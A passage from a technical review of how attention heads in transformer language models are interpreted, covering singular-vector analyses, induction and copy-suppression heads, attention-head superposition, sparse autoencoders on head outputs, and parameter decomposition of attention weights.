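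A feature can also take up several dimensions. Lee and colleagues found that categories such as fruits and vehicles took up one dimension each in heads of Llama 3.1 8B that find items of a requested category in a list. In heads that look up which box holds an object, the order of the boxes took up two or three dimensions and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. The individual axes within a ten-dimensional feature don't necessarily mean anything, even if unequal singular values make them unique.

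### One decomposition for a rotary head

Rotary encoding replaces $W_{QK}$ with a family of matrices, one for each offset between tokens, each with its own SVD. Franco and colleagues extended their small model to this case, using a head with five rotation planes and texts of 16 tokens. Three feature pairs had to match at any distance. The target for a fourth pair varied with distance as a cosine at the frequency of the second-fastest plane. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of $W_{QK}(0)$, the matrix for offset zero. The head used the slower planes for the first three pairs and the second-fastest plane for the fourth.

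This test favoured offset zero, because a cosine is largest there. But if a head's queries use only the first axis of a plane and its keys only the second, the plane contributes nothing at offset zero, and its contribution at other offsets is proportional to the sine of the rotation angle between the tokens. That contribution is therefore absent from $W_{QK}(0)$ and its singular vectors. Pythia doesn't settle the question, because it rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates.

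Moving the rotation into the residual vectors, as described earlier, preserves every plane while still using a single SVD, because the adjusted vectors carry the offset. This method requires inverting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ on the directions they read. According to *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, the inversion is numerically safe in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, where the ratio of largest to smallest singular value stays below 1,000. The singular directions still combine planes with different frequencies, so an analyst interested in position may prefer to analyze the planes separately.

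With query-key normalisation, $W_{QK}$ no longer determines the attention pattern, so its singular vectors leave out part of what the head does.

### Directions fitted to data

Features that aren't perpendicular, or that outnumber the head's dimensions, need a larger set of directions. The query and key dictionaries mentioned earlier, which are fitted to the attention pattern, are one way to provide it. In three layers of GPT-2 small, each dictionary had 2,400 entries, of which only 14 to 20 were active on a typical token. A second training step then kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of the possible links between query and key entries.

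Lee and colleagues list other work that uses features from sparse autoencoders, by Ge and colleagues (2024), Kamath and colleagues (2025) and Friedman and colleagues (2025). If $d_m$ are feature directions in the residual stream and $f_m(x)$ their strengths in a token, then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, \big(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\big).$$

The number in brackets is how much attention the head adds when one token has feature $m$ and another has feature $n$. It doesn't depend on the coordinates inside the head, and the directions $d_m$ needn't be perpendicular.

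Features from a learned dictionary depend on training choices, such as the dictionary's size and the penalty that keeps few entries active, so two analysts of the same model can get different features. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, 80 to 95 percent of the entries never became active, and many of the rest were hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and don't use the model's weights, whereas an SVD takes one computation per head and has no settings to tune.

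Lee and colleagues' own method works without a dictionary, but a person has to name the feature. For a feature such as "belongs to the requested category", they average the products $q k^\top$ over keys that have it, subtract the same average over keys that lack it, and take the SVD of the difference. For category, this gave a five-dimensional space. Swapping the keys' components in that space moved far more attention from one category to another than swapping them in a random subspace did, but it didn't move all of the attention. For the boxes, swapping both the order and the identity components moved most of the attention.

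This SVD acts on queries and keys, so unlike an SVD of $W_{QK}$, it depends on the basis chosen for them. Multiplying the keys by $M$ and the queries by $M^{-\top}$ turns the difference matrix $D$ into $M^{-\top} D M^\top$. The exact rank stays the same and the subspaces transform with the queries and keys, but the singular values can change. Lee and colleagues count how many singular values make up 99 percent of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, so the dimension they assign to a feature can depend on the stored weights. Rotary encoding in Llama restricts $M$ but still allows each rotary plane to be scaled freely. Mapping queries and keys back to the residual stream before averaging would remove this dependence.

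## Whether trained models compute one function per head

By the uniqueness theorem, the function a layer computes determines its division into heads. Researchers often also assume that each head does one job a person could name, such as "attend to the previous token". The theorem doesn't settle whether this is true, so the evidence has to come from trained models.

### Removing heads

In 2019, two groups removed heads from translation models to see which ones mattered. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model a learned gate and penalised open gates. Closing 38 of them lowered BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Most of the heads that stayed open longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to neighbouring words, grammatically related words or rare words.

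Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a trained model without retraining it. Removing a head changed the BLEU score significantly for only eight of the 96 encoder heads, and in four of those eight cases the score improved.

The first study is some evidence that each head computes one function, though the model kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could have taken on functions of the removed ones. The second mainly shows that heads overlap. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) found a similar overlap in the weights, where different heads had learned to compare tokens in the same subspaces. About a third of the dimensions captured almost all the energy of the heads' combined query-key matrix, although individual heads were not low-rank on average.

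### Induction heads

The best-known specialised heads are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in the second layer of a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. These heads continue repeated text. If "Dursley" follows "Mrs" early in a passage, then at the next "Mrs" an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

This takes two heads in a row. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also carries information about "Mrs". The induction head builds its keys from this copied information and its queries from the current token. The query at the second "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Dursley", and the value-output matrix copies "Dursley" from that position.

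Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The heads still attended to the places the account predicts. The weights also fit the account, since the matrices for matching and copying both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they map tokens to themselves.

Later work described the function of induction heads more broadly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad range of text. Induction heads in early layers often matched tokens literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages or between opposites. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matched the vowel sound and then copied the line break, as a literal induction head copies the token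 after an exact match.

Heads with the same role can also be nearly interchangeable. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) shuffled the query-key matrices among a model's induction heads and found no significant drop in the probabilities of correct predictions. "Induction" therefore describes a type of head well, but not the differences between individual induction heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

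In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small in terms of heads. The behaviour was completing the earlier sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with outputs recorded on altered prompts and traced which later heads the change affected.

Their explanation uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and the inhibition heads pass this information to the mover heads at the last position.

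Removing all three main mover heads lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by only about 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit also contained heads that made the right answer less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained one of them in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. This rule accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text, which makes it one of the strongest cases for a head with a single function.

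Other follow-ups weakened the case for one function per head. The singular-vector studies found separable signals inside individual inhibition and mover heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* showed that several small, complete circuits with different structures can each reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. Finding a set of heads that explains a task is therefore not enough to show that the model divides the task that way.

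### Why heads are large

Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that heads are, in a sense, "large". A head has one attention pattern but can copy as many dimensions as it has value coordinates, often 64 or 128. A head that only detected whether a text is in the first, second or third person would need to attend to earlier pronouns but copy very little, leaving most of its value space unused.

We might therefore expect training to give such a head additional functions. Several functions can share one softmax if they are rarely needed at the same token, and the head can write their results in different directions. If two are needed at the same token, they compete for attention because the weights in a row sum to one.

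A second limit is that a single function can require more than one head. Once a head has attended to a token, what it copies depends only on that token and not on the token it is copying to. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". If one head uses an earlier "keep" to predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", it must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. More than one head would have to work together to avoid this mistake.

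### A toy model of attention head superposition

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied this limit in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". They chose rules that share the earlier token but need different predictions, so a second rule might be "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5".

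A single head can't follow both rules, because it writes a multiple of the same vector $W_{OV} x_0$ whether it attends to 0 from 1 or from 2. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. Jermyn and colleagues called this attention head superposition, by analogy with layers that represent more features than they have neurons.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can follow many such rules with zero loss. Head A always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had appeared. Head B attends to 0 if it has appeared. Otherwise, head B attends to the current token and writes the opposite of head A's output.

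| Earlier text | Current token | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains 0 | 1 | raises 4 | writes nothing | raises 4 |
| contains 0 | 2 | raises 5 | writes nothing | raises 5 |
| no 0 | 1 | raises 4 | lowers 4 | no change |
| no 0 | 2 | raises 5 | lowers 5 | no change |

An analyst who studied head A alone would conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. The trained models were even harder to interpret because they divided the rules between the heads, so neither head had a consistent role. Once the team understood the algorithm, they were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word, because two heads cooperating to compute a conditional is different from many features being represented in few dimensions.

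*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* uses a task intended as a better example, in which the current token is fixed and the right prediction depends on several earlier tokens together. If the right answer is different when A appears with B than when A appears with C, a head that attends to A still copies the same thing in both cases, so again the heads have to combine their outputs. A two-head model solved the task perfectly with nested conditions, in which a head attends to one token if it is present and to another if not.

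A third model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), was closer to the original idea. It started with five "true" heads, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse value-output matrix, and learned to combine them into two. The five heads formed a regular geometric pattern, as features do when they outnumber the neurons they share. With dense value-output matrices, the effect mostly disappeared. The model received the attention patterns as inputs and mixed them linearly. A real head has to produce its pattern with a softmax, so the result doesn't show that query and key weights could learn the same arrangement.

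### Evidence for spreading in language models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested for spreading across heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could move information with its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. A second version, which tied every feature to one head, usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

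Some of that gap is unavoidable because a feature tied to one head is a special case of a feature that can use several. The comparison also shows only that a mixture describes the layer more compactly. Jermyn and colleagues treated the comparison as moderate evidence for superposition across heads.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wanted an example from a real language model of a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. They still knew of no confirmed case. In October, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reported that three behaviours in one attention layer of a language model, including attention to the previous token, span several heads. Whether these behaviours qualify depends on what each head does. If several heads each visibly attend to the previous token, for example, they are redundant, but that behaviour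 doesn't qualify because each head makes sense by itself.

### Heads with several jobs

Conversely, one head can have several jobs. Earlier work found that an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 measures the width of a line of text, attending from one line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues examined this head over a broad sample of text and found that it also attends from the second token to the first in years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also joins the pieces of long words, as in "interpret" and "ability".

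These three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours when plotted along their main directions of variation. Unlike the query and key plots, the output plot doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside the head.

One head can have several jobs without any superposition, because it can write each result in a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the results without help from other heads. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to determine which one applies.

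Looking at more text can also suggest that apparently separate jobs are one job. Another head seemed to pick the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by marking what the model is about to mention, and that answering multiple-choice questions is one instance of this. Their best guess is that the head has a single broad job, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test it.

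For a third head, they isolated one rule. In 98 percent of 185 sentences that listed five cities and wrongly placed them all in one country, the country's name attended more to the one foreign city than to any of the country's own. Yet many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't clearly fit this rule. A test built around one task can show that a head performs that task, but it can't rule out other functions.

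### Hidden factors that share heads

Nobody knows the correct list of jobs for heads processing language, so a head may look confusing only because the categories are poorly chosen. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by using artificial sequences whose ideal computation is known. Several independent hidden processes, called factors, together generate each sequence. To predict the next token, a model has to keep a separate estimate of each factor's state.

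Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on data of this kind. They combined the hidden symbols of five factors into one visible token, so the model received 432 different tokens, with no sign that each was a combination. Tracking all joint states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream, and the factors occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

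The workshop paper found that factors need not have their own heads, even when their subspaces are perpendicular. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to update a single factor, and some contributed to several.

The layer's formula explains why. Let $\Pi_f$ be the projection onto the subspace of factor $f$. The update that the factor receives at position $i$ is

$$\Pi_f\, \text{output}_i = \sum_j \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, \Pi_f W^h_{OV}\, x_j.$$

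The task fixes only the total on the left, not each head's contribution. Suppose two heads read two earlier tokens. Factor 1 needs the tokens weighted $(0.7, 0.3)$, and factor 2 needs them weighted $(0.5, 0.5)$.

| | Specialised heads | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of head 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Pattern of head 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Factor 1 receives | head 1 | 0.75 × head 1 + 0.25 × head 2 |
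| Factor 2 receives | head 2 | 0.5 × head 1 + 0.5 × head 2 |
| Total weights for factor 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Total weights for factor 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Both layers do the task equally well. They don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the training data may never include an input on which the two layers disagree. The heads of each trained layer are canonical, but the task didn't require those particular heads.

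According to the workshop paper, the outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data, meaning the eigenvalues that determine how quickly old tokens lose their relevance. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, showed how these eigenvalues shape attention in a one-layer model trained on a single process with three hidden states. Attention hardly depended on which tokens came before, and with each step back it shrank by a constant factor equal to the eigenvalue $1 - 3x$, where $x$ controls how readily the process changes state. For $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55.

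If $x$ is 0.5, the eigenvalue is −0.5, and the influence of earlier tokens runs 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternating signs. Two heads can, if one attends to the tokens with positive influence and the other attends to the rest and writes with the opposite sign. Two factors with the same eigenvalue need the same pattern, so one head can handle both by writing into two subspaces. If there are fewer heads than distinct patterns, some patterns have to share a head. With more heads, many arrangements work, and training produces one of them.

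To recover the computation from shared heads, the workshop paper introduces effective subspace attention, a number that combines the attention patterns with what each head writes into a given subspace. In the simple case of the table, we can write it as

$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h c_{fh}\, A^h_{ij},$$

where $c_{fh}$ is the strength with which head $h$ writes to factor $f$. This gives $(0.7, 0.3)$ for factor 1 in both layers, although no shared head has that pattern. The calculation requires knowing each factor's subspace. In artificial data the analyst can work the subspaces out, but in a language model someone would have to find them first.

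### Head-level sparsity in a vision transformer

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) asked whether heads matter as groups of coordinates in ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 heads per layer. For each image, they estimated how much each coordinate of the heads' results contributed to the score of the predicted class, then added up the contributions within each head. They summarised the 12 totals with a sparsity index, which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one head contributes.

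Melander and colleagues compared this with groups of coordinates drawn at random from all the heads. The real heads gave slightly sparser totals, but the difference was well within the variation between images. Single coordinates had much sparser contributions, with an index sometimes above 0.5. They conclude that the heads are minimally specialised and that the active coordinates span many of them.

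The test measures whether a few heads dominate on each image, not whether each head computes one function. Twelve heads with twelve distinct functions would score near zero if the model used all twelve on every image. A head's total contribution doesn't depend on the basis of its values if positive and negative contributions are added together, but the random groups and the sparsity of single coordinates do depend on that basis. The result is evidence against this classifier relying on a few heads for each image, but it doesn't show much about what any head computes.

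### Ablation and recurring heads

One argument for treating heads as units is that removing a head is a well-defined experiment. At least under the theorem's conditions, a head's output is the same in every equivalent set of weights, so the effect of removing it is too. In a standard head, the effect of removing a single value coordinate may differ between equivalent sets of weights.

Removing a head is a well-defined experiment, but the result can be hard to interpret. In the specialised layer in the table, removing head 1 eliminates the update to factor 1 and does not affect factor 2. In the shared layer, the same removal reduces factor 1's weights from $(0.7, 0.3)$ to $(0.025, 0.225)$ and factor 2's from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.05, 0.45)$. This result would show that the head matters for both factors, but not what is computed for either. Backup heads cause the opposite error, since they can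 make an important head look dispensable.

Specialised heads also recur in different models, which would be unlikely if heads had no natural roles. Induction heads occur in small attention-only models, in Claude Haiku 3.5 and in models with latent attention, where *Through the Bottleneck* found them concentrated in one layer instead of spread over several. Its proposed explanation is that an induction head needs matching information in its keys and values, which the shared latent in a single layer can provide.

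A few types of head recur across models, but not every head does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable from run to run, and they diverged more in deeper models. In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model's function than other heads in the same layer, so an analyst can't dismiss them as noise. Training with weight decay made heads considerably more stable, so how well a catalogue of heads carries over from one model to another depends partly on how the models were trained.

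## Units that span several heads

If several heads perform a function together, no single head corresponds to it. Some analysts therefore learn units from a whole layer at once, so that a unit can span several heads. Their methods differ in what they decompose.

| Method | What it breaks up | What training has to match | One unit | The model's own heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | result vectors of all heads, joined end to end | the same vectors | a direction through all the results | stay, with their patterns |
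| Low-rank sparse attention | the layer's whole function | the layer's output | a small head that copies one direction | new heads replace them |
| Parameter decomposition | weight matrices, with all heads stacked | the model's predictions | a rank-one piece of one matrix | stay, but pieces run across them |

### Sparse autoencoders on head results

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joined the result vectors of all the heads in a layer into one long vector $r$ and approximated it as

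$$r \approx b + \sum_i f_i(r)\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ have length one, and the strengths $f_i$ are zero or positive. Training adjusts the directions to rebuild $r$ with few nonzero strengths. A separate autoencoder for each head would miss features that exist only as a combination of several heads' results.

In GPT-2 small, 3 to 21 features were active on a typical token, depending on the layer. The reconstructions preserved 76 to 99 percent of the model's performance, where 0 percent means replacing the layer's output with zeros and 100 percent means a perfect copy. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80 percent of the features they sampled. One feature in a smaller model predicts "board" if the current token came before "board" earlier in the text, so it performs induction for a single word.

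Each direction consists of one slice $d_{i,h}$ per head, and Kissane and colleagues use the slices' lengths to estimate how much each head contributes to the feature:

$$\text{share}_{i,h} = \frac{|d_{i,h}|}{\sum_g |d_{i,g}|}.$$

They then examined the ten features with the highest shares for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 percent of the heads have several unrelated roles. The features also helped them distinguish induction heads that had seemed redundant. Some mainly continue a repetition when a long stretch of text matches, while others need only a short match.

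These shares depend on the coordinates inside each head. Suppose two heads have one value coordinate each and a feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives shares of 43 and 57 percent. If we multiply the first head's values by 10 and divide the matching column of $W_O$ by 10, the model computes the same function, but the feature now points along $(6, 0.8)$ and the shares become 88 and 12 percent. The slice writes the vector $W_O^h d_{i,h}$ to the residual stream, and shares based on this vector's length are the same in every equivalent set of weights. Scaling a whole head evenly doesn't reorder its list of features, but stretching some of its directions more than others can. Weight decay discourages such stretches, so the original shares may still be reasonable in practice.

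The features also depend on the coordinates, as they do in other dictionaries trained on squared error inside a head. Training on the layer's output $W_O r$ would avoid this. Kissane and colleagues considered this approach and expected to find the same features, although the two dictionaries could differ because they weigh errors differently. With a dictionary trained on the output, an analyst can still calculate each head's contribution to a feature on a given text, because the output is a sum over heads and a feature's strength, before its final cutoff at zero, is a linear function of that sum.

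Jermyn and colleagues trained similar autoencoders on the values of their 18-layer model. A single autoencoder for layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones at the same error, which suggests that features can span layers as well as heads. They also point out that autoencoders on attention outputs can't explain why a head attends where it does. These autoencoders start from the result vectors, which are computed after the softmax.

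### Layers made of many small heads

To explain the attention patterns too, one can train a new attention layer with many more heads to imitate the old one. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a penalty on each new head of the form

$$\big( \|W_{QK}\|_*\, \|W_{OV}\|_* \big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A small calculation explains the limits on $\beta$. A head that performs two independent skip-trigrams of unit strength has a sum of 2 in both matrices and costs $4^\beta$. Two separate heads cost 1 each, which is cheaper if $\beta$ is above one half. An induction head that matches in $N$ dimensions and copies $M$ dimensions costs $(NM)^\beta$, while splitting it into $NM$ heads of rank one costs $NM$, which is more if $\beta$ is below one. So the penalty favours separating unrelated rules but keeping an induction head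 whole. It also depends only on the two canonical matrices. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy, and Jermyn and colleagues moved to simpler experiments because the layer was hard to train.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, used a stricter design. Each of their units reads one direction $w_v$ from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction $w_o$. Its strength at position $i$ is

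$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (w_v \cdot x_j),$$

where $A$ is the unit's own attention pattern. At each position, only the units with the largest strengths contribute to the output, and training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| New units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
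| Units that share one set of query and key weights | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and new | 2.25 and 18 million | 64 and 512 million |

He et al. couldn't make the query and key weights as small as the value weights without a clear loss in performance, so they kept queries and keys at the original width and shared them within groups of units to save parameters. Each group closely resembles an ordinary head whose value coordinates switch on and off separately. The method therefore still divides units by softmax, but it learns that division anew during training.

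About a quarter of the units corresponded to several of the original heads. In Pythia-160M, one unit that predicts "you" by induction was split almost evenly between two induction heads in the same layer. In Llama, six units moved the numbers in "36+62=" to the last position, three for each number. For the first number, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and a third to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

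Language models scored the units about as interpretable as autoencoder features. The units did significantly better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15. But most of the units never became active. *Llamascopium*, the project page of OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind this work, attributes such dead features mainly to attention outputs that lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

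In February 2026 OpenMOSS combined these layers with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, to replace both the attention and MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides such a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, with about 16,000 attention units per layer. The tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to a unit's attention (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). These pairs help explain why a unit attends where it does, which an autoencoder on results leaves unexplained.

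Training uses only the layer's inputs and outputs, so changing the coordinates inside the original heads doesn't affect it. A unit's strength needs a convention, because doubling $w_v$ and halving $w_o$ leaves their product unchanged. He and colleagues give every $w_o$ length one. However, matching the original layer's output doesn't show that the replacement works the same way inside. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises this objection to replacement models in general, since a wider layer can carry out computations that the original couldn't. The new attention layers have eight times as many parameters as the old ones, so the replacement's attention patterns are only a hypothesis about the original model.

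### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the model's architecture and splits its weight matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

$W_Q$ stacks the rows of all heads. Each of its subcomponents reads one direction, $V_c$, from the residual stream and adds a multiple of $U_c$ to the joint query, so $U_c$ has a slice $U_c^h$ for each head. Subcomponents of $W_K$ and $W_V$ have the same form, while those of $W_O$ read from the results of all heads and write one direction to the residual stream. Like an SVD, this splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but the pieces needn't be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows.

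Any matrix has countless such splits, so training looks for one in which few subcomponents matter at a time. A separate network assigns each subcomponent $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

An important subcomponent must stay at full strength, while one with importance zero can have any strength from zero to one. The model's predictions should stay the same under any mask that sets strengths within these limits. Training tests this with random masks and with masks optimised to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. Other penalties encourage low importance, infrequent use and a small difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original matrix.

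This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing but removing only one does, so the method must count both as important. Without this rule, the method could create a separate subcomponent for every training text, switch on the right one each time, and match the predictions without revealing anything about the model. The rule also seems to keep the number of subcomponents in use stable. When the number available grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in sparse replacements for MLP layers grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. A stable count doesn't prove that each run finds the same subcomponents, but it removes the arbitrary choice of how many to use.

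*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) successfully applied an earlier method of this kind to a toy model of induction. The model's first layer used one query subcomponent at the token to be copied, and one key and one value subcomponent at the token before it. Removing position information from that query reduced its attention to the previous token from 1.0 to 0.09.

### One score for every pair and every head

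The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers, 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, each 128 wide, with rotary encoding. The method split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed live, with an average of 205 in use per token. The second attention layer, which the paper numbers layer 1, had 15 live subcomponents in $W_Q$, 48 in $W_K$, 226 in $W_V$ and 97 in $W_O$. If these live subcomponents captured the layer fully, the 768 query coordinates of its six heads would depend on only 15 numbers read from each token.

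Substituting the subcomponents into the score for a head $h$ at offset $\tau$ gives, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$,

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\, \Big[ U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h \Big]\, (V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the receiving token activates query subcomponent $c$, and the last measures how strongly the other token activates key subcomponent $c'$. Only the number in brackets, the interaction strength, changes with the head and the offset. A pair therefore depends on the same two properties in all six heads, but it can raise the score in one head, lower it in another and have no effect in a third. Layer 1 has $15 \times 48 = 720$ live pairs.

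### Attention to recent tokens

In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend to it. Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7 percent of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8 percent. In head 1 and other heads, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively further back.

If both readings were exactly constant, the pair would add a fixed function of distance to every score, and that function would differ between heads. Barbero and colleagues' construction of a previous-token head works the same way.

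Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence that one piece of $W_Q$ matters to several heads, but 316 is also the largest query subcomponent, which biases the comparison towards finding a larger effect for it.

Removing query subcomponent 316 affects more than its interaction with 329. It also affects the interaction with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. That interaction draws attention to boundaries in the text, reaching many tokens back in head 4 but only a few in heads 0 and 5. Subtracting only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores is therefore a more specific test. On the prompts examined, this also removed attention to the recent past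 in all the heads that had it.

The heads mostly copy different information from those recent tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared the subspaces that the heads' value-output matrices read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. These subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The subspaces that the matrices write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Overlap this close to chance shows little redundancy, but it doesn't prove that the information is divided among the heads evenly or by design.

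Using several heads plausibly helps because one head can copy at most 128 dimensions of the previous token's 768-dimensional vector, while several heads with the same attention pattern and different value spaces can copy more. If so, the behaviour is one unit in the queries and keys but several in the values and outputs.

### Why a piece may span heads

Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have nonzero weights in every head. The paper treats this only as weak evidence of shared computation, and the training penalties are another reason for caution. Suppose head 1 uses the query slice $a$ whenever a token has some property, and head 2 uses the slice $b$ whenever it has the same property. The method could use two subcomponents, with $U = (a, 0)$ and $U = (0, b)$, or one with $U = (a, b)$. Both options add up to the same matrix, but the penalties favour the second because it has only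 one active subcomponent.

The merged piece correctly represents both heads as reading the same direction, but it doesn't show that their uses of it depend on each other. Removing its slices one head at a time would help test for that dependence. The distinction matters most for pieces that are active on nearly every token, because the penalties then do little to separate mechanisms that could share a reading direction.

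A second behaviour spans fewer heads. Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. It interacts with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together, the three subcomponents detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Their interactions are strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent in the other heads.

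The detector is crude because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The result still shows that the method can find fairly local computations. Pieces vary in how many heads they span, and an analyst has to measure this for each pair.

These results are compatible with the estimate by He et al. that only a quarter of their units spread over several heads. They studied different models, and each of their units copies a single direction, so two heads that share an attention pattern but copy different information would appear as different units.

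### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The subcomponents reproduce the model well when all of them are active and less well when the method keeps only those it classifies as important. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
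| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that keeps only the important pieces performs about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. These figures cover the attention and MLP matrices of all four layers, so they don't measure how accurate the account of layer 1 alone is.

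Masks chosen to cause damage are a bigger problem. The table gives the divergence between the original predictions and the predictions under these masks, where zero means they are identical.

| Steps the optimiser takes | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

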